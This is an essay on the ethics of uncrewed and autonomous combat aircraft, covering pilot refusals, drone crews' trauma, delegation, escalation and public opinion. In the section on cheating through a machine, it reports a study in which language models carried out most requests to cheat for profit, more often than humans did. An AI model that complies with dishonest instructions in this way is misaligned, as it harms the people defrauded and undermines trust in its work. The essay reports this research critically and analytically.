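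In September 2003, 27 Israeli pilots, including many reservists, signed a letter refusing to take part in air strikes on Palestinian population centres. The year before, an Israeli jet had dropped a one-ton bomb on the Gaza home of a Hamas commander, killing him and more than a dozen other people, many of them children. The pilots refused while they were on the ground, before they had been given a particular target, so remote pilots could have signed the same letter. The air force grounded the active pilots who had signed and continued its strikes.

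In February 2011, two Libyan air force colonels flew their Mirage fighters to Malta and said they had refused orders to bomb protesters in Benghazi. They had to be aboard to escape Muammar Gaddafi's government and deprive it of two jets. If they had been flying drones from a base near Tripoli, they could still have refused, but guards could have arrested them and another crew could have taken over within minutes.

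### Air forces whose crews kept bombing

These pilots are famous partly because few others did what they did. In June 2012 a Syrian colonel flew his MiG-21 to Jordan and asked for asylum. Most of his colleagues stayed, and the air force bombed Syrian towns for years afterwards. Helicopter crews pushed barrels of explosives out over neighbourhoods where they must have known families lived.

Myanmar's armed forces have repeatedly bombed villages since seizing power in 2021. In April 2023 a jet attacked a gathering in the village of Pazigyi, then a helicopter fired on the survivors. More than 150 people died, including many children. The helicopter's crew were close enough to see people running away.

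Nobody knows what proportion of crews refuse unlawful orders, because a pilot may miss on purpose or pretend that a bomb failed to release, and never tell anyone. But governments can choose pilots for their loyalty, threaten their families, and stop using anyone who hesitates. If an air force has 100 pilots and needs ten each day to bomb a city, the bombing can continue even if 80 refuse, with the other 20 taking turns.

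Refusal therefore restrains a government only when so many people refuse that it can't replace them. That still matters, because a ruler who needs 20 willing pilots may not find them, while a ruler with autonomous jets needs none. He would still need people to maintain the jets, load the bombs and enter the targets. They could refuse too, though many might not know what the jets were going to attack.

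### Whether refusal needs a cockpit

Two of the best-known decisions not to fire came from people who weren't flying. Whetham and Payne describe one by Admiral Woodward, who commanded the British fleet on its way to the Falklands in 1982. He chose not to shoot down an aircraft that was approaching as if to attack, although he had legal permission to fire and his own rules allowed it. The aircraft was a Brazilian airliner flying from Durban to Rio de Janeiro.

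The other was Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in a bunker near Moscow in 1983 when his early-warning system indicated an American nuclear attack. He judged it a false alarm and reported it as one, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles. He reasoned soundly about base rates while looking at a screen.

Refusing to fire requires a person with enough information to have doubts, and the authority and courage to act on them. That person may be in a bunker or on a ship. The cockpit adds some practical protection, because commanders can't replace a pilot in mid-air as easily as a remote operator, and the pilot may be able to fly to another country. A democracy could protect a remote crew's ability to refuse by requiring commanders to record every refusal and forbidding them to give the same shot to another crew without a review, though Gaddafi wouldn't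 have adopted such a rule.

### Software that refuses

Software can already decline to act in a simple sense. Engineers could program a jet never to release a bomb within 500 metres of a listed hospital, even if its commander ordered it to. Such a rule might have saved the 42 people killed at the Kunduz hospital, if the hospital was on the list and the software knew exactly where the gunship was aiming.

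It would be much harder to build software that could do what Woodward did. The approaching aircraft met the criteria for an attack, but he still doubted that he should fire. Whetham and Payne say it isn't clear how to develop an AI that would keep asking questions after all the relevant criteria were met. One idea, which they credit to the AI researcher Stuart Russell, is to make software uncertain about what people want, so that it tries to find out before it acts. They worry that this might produce "indecisive ditherers". This approach would also be of little use if the enemy had jammed the link, because the software would have nobody to ask.

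Software that often refused to fire would also cause deaths. If troops under fire called for help and the software misidentified a mortar team as farmers, the jet would not fire and the troops might die. An air force would have to decide how many wrongful refusals to accept to avoid one wrongful attack.

Even excellent software wouldn't solve the problem in the Libyan case. Gaddafi's colonels could refuse because he didn't control their consciences, but a government usually controls the software in its own jets. It can program the jets to disobey a reckless lieutenant, but it can also reprogram them if they would disobey the president. A country that exports armed jets could include some limits that the buyer couldn't remove, such as a ban on attacking the buyer's own cities, but a ruler who planned to bomb those cities would presumably buy from another supplier.

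## Whether distance and delegation make killing easier

Some opponents of uncrewed aircraft worry that the people who use them will be less troubled by killing. They think a pilot in danger above her target is troubled most, a remote operator less, and a commander who leaves the choice to software least. If they are right, each of these steps away from the cockpit makes killing easier, and people may do more of it.

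Distance and delegation need separate evidence because a Predator crew kills from another continent without delegating the decision to an AI, while a commander could let an AI-piloted jet only a few miles away choose its targets.

The worry also assumes that people are reluctant to kill. In 1947 the military historian S. L. A. Marshall claimed that fewer than a quarter of soldiers fired their weapons in combat. Critics have since accused him of inventing interviews. According to The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing On Killing Remotely* (2022), later writers have still generally accepted that the reluctance exists, and Wayne Phelps's book *On Killing Remotely* extends the idea to drone crews.

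### Ladybirds in the next room

In 2017, Abraham Rutchick, a psychologist at California State University, Northridge, published one of the first experiments on distance and killing. He used ladybirds because "everyone likes ladybugs", as he explained in CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017).

Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes an experiment in which 317 students each received ten ladybirds in clear capsules and a machine that seemed to grind them up. The students had to kill at least two and could kill all ten. Some sat two feet from the machine, while others operated it from another room and watched by video. The remote students killed more. The machine was fake, so no ladybirds died.

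Half of the remote students believed that the machine was on the other side of the country, but they did not kill significantly more than those who believed it was in the same building. Using a screen seems to have mattered more than physical distance. This makes the experiment harder to use in defense of cockpits, because a pilot who bombs through an infrared camera is looking at a screen too.

Rutchick's group has since repeated the experiment with a different result. Katz, McManus and colleagues (2026), in *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing*, analysed data from 205 students. Those in the same room killed 6.4 ladybirds on average and those in another room killed 7.0, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But the remote students felt less bad about it, scoring 5.1 on a nine-point scale of negative feeling, compared with 5.9 for the others. The 2017 experiment had shown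 a clear difference in killing but not in feeling.

Both effects pointed in the same direction both times, so distance probably has some effect, but its effect on killing looks small. Katz and colleagues also found that students who felt less bad killed more, and they suggest that unpleasant feelings hold people back. But they asked about feelings only after the killing, and they accept that the order of events is unclear. A student who had just killed nine ladybirds might have played down how much it bothered him.

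Killing insects is very different from killing people, and nobody ordered the students to kill or told them that the ladybirds threatened their friends. The comparison also fits aircraft badly, because neither a fighter pilot nor a drone operator works two feet from the person she kills. Both are more like the students in the other room.

### What each crew sees

A drone crew often sees much more of a target than a fighter pilot does. According to WRVO (2011), drone pilots may watch the same piece of ground for days or months. They see people with their families and learn their routines, and may then receive an order to shoot. Truthdig's *Stress Disorders and Drone Pilots* quotes the epidemiologist Jean Otto as saying that drone pilots "witness the carnage", whereas pilots of crewed aircraft "get out of there as soon as possible".

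The way a drone fires makes it hard for its crew to look away. Campo (2015) explains that after the pilot releases the weapon, the sensor operator keeps the camera on the target and may have to guide the weapon with a laser. Both watch the video throughout the attack. An F-16 pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb, by contrast, can turn for home before it lands.

*The Distance Paradox*, an article in a Royal Air Force journal, traces how weapons have put more and more physical and psychological distance between fighters and their targets. It argues that Reaper crews are physically farther away than ever, but that the aircraft's cameras bring them psychologically closer by letting them see the target as a person again. Lee (2019), in *Reaper Distance Paradox and Remote Air Operations*, quotes a crew member who had killed from both conventional aircraft and a Reaper and was surprised that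 "the body's reactions are the same", including a dry mouth and nausea.

One man's memory is weak evidence, but Joseph Campo's study, which found no effect of earlier cockpit experience, also suggests that most drone pilots feel something. About 74% of those he interviewed reported an emotional reaction to their first strike, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not Playing Around*. C4ISRNET's *RPA crews react emotionally to combat, study finds* (2015) reports that he also found 22 cases in which pilots had permission to fire but held back because they thought the situation didn't call for it or the attack would do too much collateral damage. It would help to know how many times the drone pilots did fire, and how often pilots in cockpits hold back in similar situations.

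### What the medical records show

If remote killing meant little to drone pilots, they might have fewer mental health problems than pilots who fly over the battlefield. In a 2013 study in the Armed Forces Health Surveillance Center's *Medical Surveillance Monthly Report*, Jean Otto and Bryant Webber looked for a difference in US Air Force medical records from 2003 to 2011. They compared 709 drone pilots with 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan.

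The drone pilots had more problems, at 25.0 new cases per 1,000 pilots a year compared with 15.9. But they had deployed more often, and more of them had a history of such problems. After Otto and Webber adjusted for these differences and for age and length of service, the drone pilots' rate was only about 10% higher, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 10% lower to 50% higher.

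These records can't show how each group feels about killing. Most of the drone pilots had previously deployed as pilots of crewed aircraft, and only 82 of the 709 had never deployed. The cases include marriage counselling, and Otto and Webber did not separate pilots who had killed from those who hadn't. Pilots also have a strong reason to avoid doctors, because the Air Force grounds anyone with a mental health diagnosis until treatment has worked.

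Anonymous surveys partly avoid that problem. In *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators*, Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,084 people and found that 4.3% had the pattern of symptoms that defines post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Medical records had put the figure below 1%. Estimates for troops returning from deployment range from 10% to 18%. About half of the operators contacted didn't respond, and they may have been better or worse off than those who did.

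Operators who worked more than 50 hours a week, or had spent more than two years in the post, were more likely to have these symptoms. Tiredness may therefore explain some of the distress that seems to come from killing. Emotional exhaustion is also a poor measure of how killing affects crews, because in earlier surveys that Otto and Webber cite, high levels of it were more common among crews of the Global Hawk, an unarmed surveillance drone (33%), than among Predator and Reaper crews (19.5%).

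The abstract of *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019) describes a survey of 715 drone crew members who had witnessed at least one traumatic event as it happened. According to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2019), 6.15% of them met the criteria for PTSD. Crew members were more likely to have symptoms if they had seen more attacks that killed bystanders or felt they shared responsibility for a bystander's death.

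This looks like *moral injury*, which is lasting distress from having done, allowed or seen something one believes to be wrong. A soldier whose convoy hits a mine may have nightmares because he nearly died, while a sensor operator who has never been in danger may have them because a child walked into view after the missile left the aircraft. The survey can't show whether the self-blame or the distress came first, since people who are already depressed may blame themselves more. But its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that crews see the people on their screens as figures in a game.

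The evidence therefore gives little support to the first step of the claim, that moving pilots from the cockpit to a ground-control trailer makes killing easier. A more relevant question would be whether killing becomes easier when people see less, as when an F-22 pilot approves a target shown as a symbol on a map.

### Cheating through a machine

The best recent experiments on delegation are about lying for money. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues showed 597 Americans the same ten rolls of a die and paid them one cent for each point they reported. An honest participant earned 35 cents, and one who reported a six every time earned 60.

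Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had a machine report for them, and the researchers varied how these participants instructed it. The last column below gives a rough military equivalent, which was not part of the experiment.

| How the participant reported | Share who were honest | Rough equivalent for an armed jet |
|---|---|---|
| Reported each roll in person | About 95% | A person chooses each target |
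| Wrote a rule for each number | About 75% | A commander lists the types of radar to attack and when to hold fire |
| Chose examples to train the machine | About 50% | Engineers train the software on a chosen set of past strikes |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% | A commander orders the jet to weaken the enemy's air defences |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to use a machine. The results for the half who did were nearly the same.

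Köbis and colleagues think people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as cheats. Turning a dial towards profit lets people leave the machine to work out how to get it, whereas someone who writes "if the die shows one, report six" can't easily deny what she is doing. The 15% figure exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because the researchers counted people as honest only if they set the dial all the way to accuracy, but the fall from 95% is still very large.

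Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, says in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* that using AI creates "a convenient moral distance between people and their actions". In the same way, a commander who would never order a jet to bomb a radar while a family drives past might tell an AI-piloted jet to destroy as many radars as possible by dawn, without asking how it treats passing cars.

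It is uncertain whether a commander would behave as the participants did. They cheated anonymously for their own profit, while a commander gains no money from an attack and has lawyers, superiors and a written record of her orders to think about. Many attacks are also lawful, so choosing to attack isn't like choosing to cheat. Most people would also find it much harder to risk a stranger's life than to take an extra 25 cents from a university.

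Delegation can even improve behaviour. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people behaved less selfishly when they delegated to artificial agents in a *collective-risk dilemma*, in which everyone in a group may lose unless enough members contribute to a common fund. A commander who writes rules for a jet in calm conditions might likewise be more careful than a pilot under fire.

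Air forces already delegate killing, since generals order pilots to do it. The useful comparison is therefore between giving an order to a person and giving it to software. When Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked for more of it from machines than from people. In a similar game about paying tax, participants asked machines to cheat slightly more than they asked people to.

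Human and AI agents differed more in how often they obeyed. Humans carried out between 25% and 40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The language models tested, all since replaced by newer ones, carried out roughly 60% to 95%. Explicitly forbidding the particular kind of cheating reduced this more than general reminders about honesty did. If any of this carries over to war, commanders may give much the same orders as before, but with nobody below them refusing the bad ones.

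### Whether somebody ought to feel it

Some people think that whoever kills should feel how serious it is, even if the feeling does no good. A remote operator who bombed the radar beside the road, killing the family in the car, and then went cheerfully to lunch would seem not to have understood what she had done. Similarly, we would expect the lorry driver discussed earlier to feel terrible about a death that wasn't his fault. If an autonomous jet killed the family, perhaps nobody would feel as they should about the deaths.

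The obvious reply is that the killer's suffering does nothing for the dead. The victims of an operator who has nightmares for ten years are no better off than the victims of one who recovers within a week. If software could make the same attacks with the same results, it would benefit the operators by sparing them that suffering.

The effect of an operator's distress depends largely on when she feels it. Dread before an attack can make her check the road again and save the people in a car. Distress afterwards comes too late for them. It may make her more careful next time, but it may also make her hesitate when soldiers under fire need help, or drive her to quit and be replaced by someone less troubled by killing.

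Distress is also unreliable evidence of good judgement. Lee quotes a sensor operator who watched a prisoner's beheading on his screen and could not stop it. He had every reason to be upset, but he had made no decision. A callous operator, however, may kill carelessly and feel no distress. Campo's 22 cases are better evidence of judgement than any count of symptoms because they show what pilots did, and nothing suggests that those pilots had to be traumatised to do it. An air force should want crews who take killing seriously without being psychologically damaged by it, which is how Chapa describes most of the crews he knows.

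The crew may also not be the right people to bear this burden. A fifth of the operators in the Chappelle survey were 25 or younger, while the people who chose the war and approved the targets were presumably older and saw less of the results. A general required to watch video of each wrongful strike might suffer less than the sensor operator did, but he could do more to change the rules. The same requirement could apply to a commander who activates an autonomous jet, provided its cameras record what it hits.

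Blair and House, a Predator pilot and a counsellor to drone crews, recommend ways to reduce the moral and psychological hazards of drone warfare for those crews. Shorter shifts would ease exhaustion, and fewer mistaken strikes would prevent some of the worst memories. Replacing the video with symbols might also spare operators some distress, but it would do so by hiding the people they were about to kill.

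## Whether removing aircrew makes force easier to choose

Presidents and ministers, rather than the pilots and operators who carry out attacks, usually decide whether their country should fight, and the risk of aircrew being killed or captured may hold them back. If uncrewed jets remove that risk, governments may use force more often, however seriously the operators take each killing.

### How the threshold could fall

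The argument has four steps:

1. With nobody aboard, a government can attack from the air without losing any aircrew.
2. Voters blame leaders for such losses, so an uncrewed attack is politically cheaper.
3. Leaders use force when they expect to gain more from it than it costs them.
4. Some attacks that were not worth the cost with a crew aboard will therefore be worth it without one.

The philosopher John Kaag and the political scientist Sarah Kreps call this a *moral hazard*, a term from insurance. Walsh and Schulzke explain in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018) that people with insurance may take less care because somebody else will pay for the damage. In war, much of the harm would fall on foreigners near the targets.

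Not everyone accepts the second step. In an earlier monograph, *The Ethics of Drone Strikes: Does Reducing the Cost of Conflict Encourage War?*, Walsh and Schulzke (2015) discuss research suggesting that Americans will tolerate casualties if they expect to win. They also cite a Naval War College paper that calls the public's aversion to casualties a myth but finds strong evidence that politicians and senior officers believe in it. That belief may be enough for this argument, since a president who wrongly expects voters to punish him for a pilot's death will still hesitate to send pilots.

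### Compared with what?

An uncrewed jet is usually an alternative to a crewed one, rather than to an invasion. Modern air forces seldom lose crewed jets, so removing the crew makes less difference than a comparison with an invasion suggests. NATO had already fought over Kosovo without losing anyone in combat.

Suppose a government expects to gain *B* from an attack and lose *C* whether or not the aircraft have crews. With crewed aircraft, the chance of losing aircrew is *q*, and the political damage from losing them is *L*. The government will attack with crewed aircraft if *B* is greater than *C* + *qL*, and with uncrewed aircraft if *B* is greater than *C*. Removing the crew therefore changes its decision only when *B* is between *C* and *C* + *qL*. With invented values of 30 for *C* and 200 for *L*, that range is from 30 to 30 + 200*q*.

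| Enemy air defences | Chance of losing aircrew | Gain needed with a crew | Gain needed without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1% | 32 | 30 |
| Strong | 20% | 70 | 30 |

Removing the pilot hardly matters against a militia with rifles, but it matters far more against modern air defences, which the US Air Force's new uncrewed jets are meant to face. However, *C* would also be much higher against a well-armed state, because bombing one may start a war whether or not the aircraft has a pilot.

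The Predator also made attacks easier because it could watch a target for hours, an advantage separate from its pilot's safety. If presidents ordered more strikes because they had Predators, the lack of a pilot on board explains only part of the increase.

### What people say they would do

For *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, asked people in 2016 to imagine that their country or a close ally was in a territorial dispute. Half read about drones and half about crewed aircraft. They said whether they would send aircraft into the disputed area, with a 50% chance of losing them, and whether they would shoot down the other country's aircraft there. They also said whether they would respond to the loss of one of their own aircraft by shooting down the next enemy military plane, crewed or not.

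CNAS's page on the survey gives percentages for 259 members of the American public. *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts*, a news item from AFCEA, an association of military communications specialists, gives different percentages for the same survey without identifying which group they describe.

| Share in favour | Drone (CNAS) | Crewed (CNAS) | Drone (AFCEA) | Crewed (AFCEA) |
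|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending aircraft | 52% | 42% | 70% | 38% |
| Shooting down the other side's | 72% | 45% | 71% | 58% |
| Retaliating for a lost aircraft | 23% | 64% | 23% | 67% |

AFCEA's figures fit CNAS's own description better. CNAS calls the gap on shooting down aircraft "much smaller" than the gap on sending them, but its percentages show the reverse. It also calls the gap on sending aircraft statistically significant, but a ten-point gap between two groups of about 130 people could easily arise by chance. The survey is therefore good evidence that people send drones more readily, but it doesn't reliably show how much more readily.

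CNAS also surveyed 656 people with an interest in defence, nearly half of whom had served in the armed forces. They too preferred to send drones, though by a smaller margin. Among 263 Indians, the difference between drones and crewed aircraft was statistically significant only for the decision to send them. CNAS suggests that people used to clashes over Kashmir may be readier to shoot at any intruding aircraft and to retaliate for any loss, whether or not the aircraft has a crew.

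A 50% chance of losing the aircraft is far higher than American crews have faced in recent wars. Walsh and Schulzke's 2015 experiment used a scenario closer to the usual choice. They paid 3,784 Americans 40 cents each to read a mock news story about a planned attack in Yemen. Each version described a drone strike, a strike by piloted aircraft or an attack by ground troops, and gave one of four aims: fighting terrorists, stopping mass killings, restraining a hostile state or protecting a friendly government from rebels. In the version with piloted aircraft, the targets apparently had no weapons that could hit the aircraft.

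Drones had more support than ground troops for every aim, and more than piloted aircraft for every aim except stopping mass killings, where people preferred pilots. But the differences were small. The gap in support between drones and ground troops was about as large as the gap between men and women, and the gap between drones and piloted aircraft was smaller still. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones might change a close decision but would rarely make an unpopular war popular.

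Replacing a remote crew with an AI pilot shouldn't make force easier to choose by reducing the risk of casualties, because the crew is already safe. But it might do so by letting a government attack when it has too few trained crews or when the enemy is jamming its links to the aircraft.

### What presidents have done

Presidents' choices are more direct evidence than voters' views, because presidents order air strikes. Macdonald and Schneider (2017), in *Presidential Risk Orientation and Force Employment Decisions*, analysed the language of George W. Bush and Barack Obama during the war in Afghanistan to estimate how each regarded risk. In *How Will Trump Wage War?*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, they report that Obama, who was averse to risk, relied heavily on drones, while Bush was more willing to use crewed aircraft. Uncrewed strikes rose from around 50 under Bush to more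 than 500 under Obama. But Obama also had many more armed drones to use, so temperament can't explain the whole increase.

Chavez and Gannon (2023) studied American military operations from 1989 to 2021 and found that presidents with higher disapproval ratings tended to use more advanced technology. They think politically weak presidents choose it to reduce risk and keep more control over how an operation looks.

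Both studies suggest that politics affects which weapons a president picks, but they don't show that he would have done nothing if drones had not existed. If a cautious president sends a drone when he would otherwise have sent an F-16, he uses force no more often and spares a pilot some danger.

Olsthoorn's point that the alternative to a drone strike was often no strike has some support. A former official writing for CNAS (2018) recalls that drones "offered options where previously there were none". Walsh and Schulzke count roughly 122 drone strikes in Pakistan in 2010. Obama probably would not have sent pilots over Pakistan that often, since one pilot in a Pakistani prison could have ended the campaign. This is probably the best case for the argument that drones lower the threshold for using force, although it rests on a guess about what he would have done.

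### Losing a machine

Being more willing to send aircraft is less dangerous if governments react calmly to losing them. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, used war games to test whether having a crew aboard an aircraft affects the response to an attack on it. He divided 28 people with national security experience into seven teams and gave each team half an hour to plan America's response to a missile attack on one of its reconnaissance aircraft. In the scenario, four teams had lost a Predator drone, and the other three had lost an MC-12, a small crewed plane, and its crew of four.

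The teams that lost a drone proposed protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts or a show of force, but none recommended a military strike. One officer joked about the Predator, "Where do you bury the survivors?" All three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes, and an officer on one of them said that "the gloves are off". Two of the three would have sent troops across the border to recover the bodies.

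Seven games are very few, but the split was unlikely to arise by chance. If three of the teams had been going to strike whichever aircraft they lost, random assignment had only a 1 in 35 chance of giving those three the crewed plane. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from doing nothing to bombing the missile site. They favoured a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than an uncrewed one, even when rescuers had saved the pilot, so deaths alone don't explain the difference.

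All the players were on the American side, so the game did not test how an enemy would behave. That matters because people may also be more willing to shoot down a drone than a crewed aircraft. The CNAS survey suggests this, and Lin-Greenberg found it in another war game.

Treating the shares in the CNAS survey as probabilities gives a rough idea of how these effects combine. With either set of figures, drones would lead to about twice as many shootdowns as crewed aircraft in 100 disputes, but about a quarter fewer retaliations. If having drones drew countries into 30% or 40% more disputes, there would no longer be fewer retaliations overall. Governments don't decide by taking a poll, so these numbers illustrate the trade-off and shouldn't be read as predictions.

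### The night Trump called off a strike

On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a surveillance drone that cost about $130 million. President Trump approved strikes in response, then called them off. He said a general had told him that about 150 people would die, and that he stopped the strikes ten minutes beforehand because those deaths would not be proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead.

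Trump told reporters, "We had nobody in the drone," and said that a person aboard would have made "a big, big difference". An Iranian commander said that an American patrol plane with 35 people aboard had been flying nearby, and that Iran had chosen not to fire at it. If both men were telling the truth, Iran picked the drone because nobody was in it, and Trump held back for the same reason.

The World (2022), an American radio programme, credits the absence of a crew with preventing a wider war. That is plausible, but Trump also knew of the estimate of 150 deaths and had often said he wanted to avoid another war in the Middle East. The loss of a crew does not always lead to bombing, either. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 people, President Nixon sent a fleet to the area but did not attack.

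A country may find it easier to forgive the loss of an aircraft that had no crew, but the country a drone attacks has no more reason to overlook the deaths it causes. In January 2020, after a rocket attack in Iraq had killed an American contractor, Trump used a drone to kill Qassem Soleimani, one of Iran's most powerful generals. Iran retaliated by firing ballistic missiles at bases housing American troops. While its air defences were on alert that night, they shot down a Ukrainian airliner by mistake, killing all 176 people aboard.

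Lin-Greenberg expects repeated drone losses to provoke a stronger response from a government once they make it hard to carry out military operations. An air force that relied on 500 uncrewed jets might ignore one loss but would struggle to ignore a hundred. A government may also show less restraint if the enemy shoots down an FQ-44A flying beside an F-22, because the F-22's pilot would have good reason to think she was next.

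### Whether a pilot makes a threat more believable

Governments often use aircraft to threaten rather than attack. The earlier argument that risking pilots shows commitment resembles the theory of *costly signals*, which holds that a threat is more believable if it involves a risk or sacrifice that a bluffer wouldn't accept. If the theory is right, uncrewed aircraft could weaken deterrence, and an enemy who took a drone patrol for a bluff might start a war that a crewed patrol would have prevented.

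Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, challenges this theory in *Cheap fights, credible threats*. She surveyed 259 foreign military officers and found that costly signals were less credible than theorists had assumed. Stanford University's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds* lists three advantages she sees in using drones to make threats: a country can keep using them through a long conflict, the enemy can be sure of precise punishment, and drones change the relative costs of fighting.

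Her reasoning makes sense because an enemy has to judge both whether the government means its threat today and whether it will carry it out later. Suppose a government gains 5 units of benefit from each month of air patrols. If the risk to pilots brings the monthly downsides to 8 units, the enemy may expect the patrols to stop soon. If using drones reduces the downsides to 3, the enemy has good reason to expect the patrols to continue.

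But the officers were answering questions rather than facing an enemy, and the heads of government who would have to give way might judge differently. Drones also make a government's threats believable only for actions that put few of its own people at risk. A government that sends drones for ten years has not shown that it would send soldiers if the drones failed, so an enemy who can endure the strikes may wait.

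### More often, but on a smaller scale

Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, expects drones to make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. Whether that is an improvement depends on the size of each effect. Suppose a government with crewed aircraft would carry out ten operations in a decade, each killing 20 bystanders and having a 2% chance of starting a large war. With drones, that chance falls to 0.5%.

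| | Operations | Bystanders killed | Chance of at least one large war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft | 10 | 200 | 18% |
| Drones, used twice as often | 20 | 400 | 10% |
| Drones, used four times as often | 40 | 800 | 18% |

If the government used drones twice as often, 200 more bystanders would die in small operations, but the lower risk of a war that might kill 10,000 would outweigh those deaths. If it used them four times as often, the risk of a large war would be the same as before and 600 more bystanders would die.

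The table doesn't show what the extra operations achieve. According to the threshold argument, these are operations the government did not think worth risking a pilot for. That is a reason to be suspicious of them, but it doesn't prove they are wrong, because governments often place little value on saving foreigners. Zack Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu, whom Walsh and Schulzke discuss, argue that drones could make states more willing to stop atrocities abroad. The finding that Americans preferred piloted aircraft for stopping mass killings counts somewhat against their prediction, though drone strikes still had more support than ground troops.

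A lower threshold for using force is good if it lets a government stop a massacre, but bad if the government uses force to kill suspects it could have arrested. So far, most governments with armed drones have used them against people they regard as enemies, and rarely to rescue strangers. Unless that changes, any increase in attacks should count against uncrewed aircraft, though a large enough reduction in the risk of major war could outweigh it.

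Counting drone strikes can't settle this, because the count leaves out the times when leaders considered force and decided against it. Researchers would need records of those decisions, which governments usually keep secret for decades. In the meantime, they could measure how much countries' use of force changed after they acquired armed drones, and compare that with the change in similar countries without armed drones over the same years. To study escalation, they could collect every known case in which one state shot down another's aircraft, record whether anyone was aboard and whether anyone died, and compare how the states that lost the aircraft responded. They would need to include shootdowns that led to no retaliation, which are the easiest to miss.

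## Whether the public accepts aircraft without pilots

A president who worries about how voters would react to a dead pilot may also worry about how they would react to software that kills people. Ash Carter, the US defense secretary from 2015 to 2017, said "I'm certain our public will insist on a human being involved" when the armed forces use force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Need for a Human in the Loop*. Carter was talking about the decision to attack, so a remote crew would satisfy him as much as a pilot in the aircraft would.

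His claim is a prediction about what the public will approve of. Legitimacy depends instead on whether an attack can be justified to the people it binds or harms, such as the crew who must carry it out and the family driving past the radar. Even if 80% of Americans approved of bombing the radar when waiting a minute would have had no downside, nobody could justify the strike to the family.

### Crewed and uncrewed aircraft

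Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald surveyed 2,148 American adults in November 2015 for *U.S. Public Support for Drone Strikes* (CNAS, 2016). Participants read about planned air strikes, with one kind of risk varied at a time, and chose crewed aircraft, uncrewed aircraft, either or neither.

Danger to the crew made the most difference. 58% chose uncrewed aircraft when the enemy had strong air defences, but only 23% did when the enemy couldn't threaten the crew. This fits Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk fairly well, since people wanted the crew out of the aircraft mainly when being aboard was dangerous.

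Participants were more cautious about drones when civilians were near the target. In that case, 25% chose crewed aircraft and 16% chose uncrewed, and the number who wanted no strike doubled. Schneider and Macdonald suggest that participants thought drones were either less accurate or more likely to take risky shots. The second explanation seems more likely, because 60% of participants believed drones were both more precise than crewed aircraft and more likely to launch strikes.

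Many participants didn't know which aircraft had pilots. When asked to pick the armed, uncrewed aircraft from a list, 54% missed the Predator, 66% missed the Reaper, and 21% thought the F-16 had no pilot. Half believed that drones followed different rules of engagement. Their answers therefore reflect how they feel about their idea of a drone, which may change once they learn more.

The survey also asked about ten possible campaigns, including strikes on Islamic State and on Iran's nuclear facilities. Support for using uncrewed aircraft was higher than for crewed ones in every case, by an average of 15 percentage points, but most people supported using both or neither. They cared more about whether to bomb than about whether anyone was aboard. Americans don't insist on a pilot in the cockpit, but all these drones had human crews on the ground, so the survey doesn't test Carter's claim.

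### Polls about autonomous weapons

Polls with direct questions about autonomous weapons seem to support Carter. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use* reports a 2018 poll of 18,795 people, of whom 61% opposed using such weapons in war and 22% supported it. In the United States, 52% opposed it and 24% supported it. Support was highest in India, at 50%.

Campaigners for a ban rely on this poll. Human Rights Watch's *poll shows strong opposition killer robots* (2019) quotes one campaigner as saying the poll shows that the public increasingly expects governments to act. But Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, objected to this kind of question in Duck of Minerva's *building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), arguing that it doesn't separate what people think of autonomy from what they think of weapons. For example,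 a pacifist would tell Ipsos that she opposes autonomous jets, but she would also oppose the piloted F-47.

In a 2020 Ipsos poll, 66% of people who opposed autonomous weapons said that letting machines decide to kill would cross a moral line, and 53% said the weapons would be unaccountable. If those are their real reasons, more accurate software probably wouldn't change many of their minds.

### When the software makes fewer mistakes

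Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion*, asked 999 Americans whether a commander should attack with a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one. In the imagined scenario, he leads a United Nations-backed force fighting Boko Haram, an Islamist insurgency in Nigeria, and suspects that a village contains a training camp.

The researchers varied what people read about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents, and they report the results as *odds ratios*. The odds are the share of people who chose the autonomous drone divided by the share who chose the other drone, so if 7% chose the autonomous one, the odds are 7 to 93. The last column below converts the ratios into rough percentages.

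| What participants read | Odds of choosing the autonomous drone, compared with the row above | Approximate share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about error rates | – | 7% |
| Both drones are equally risky for civilians | 2.0 times as high | 13% |
| The remote-controlled drone is somewhat riskier | 10.2 times as high | 61% |
| The remote-controlled drone is much riskier | 1.2 times as high | 66% |

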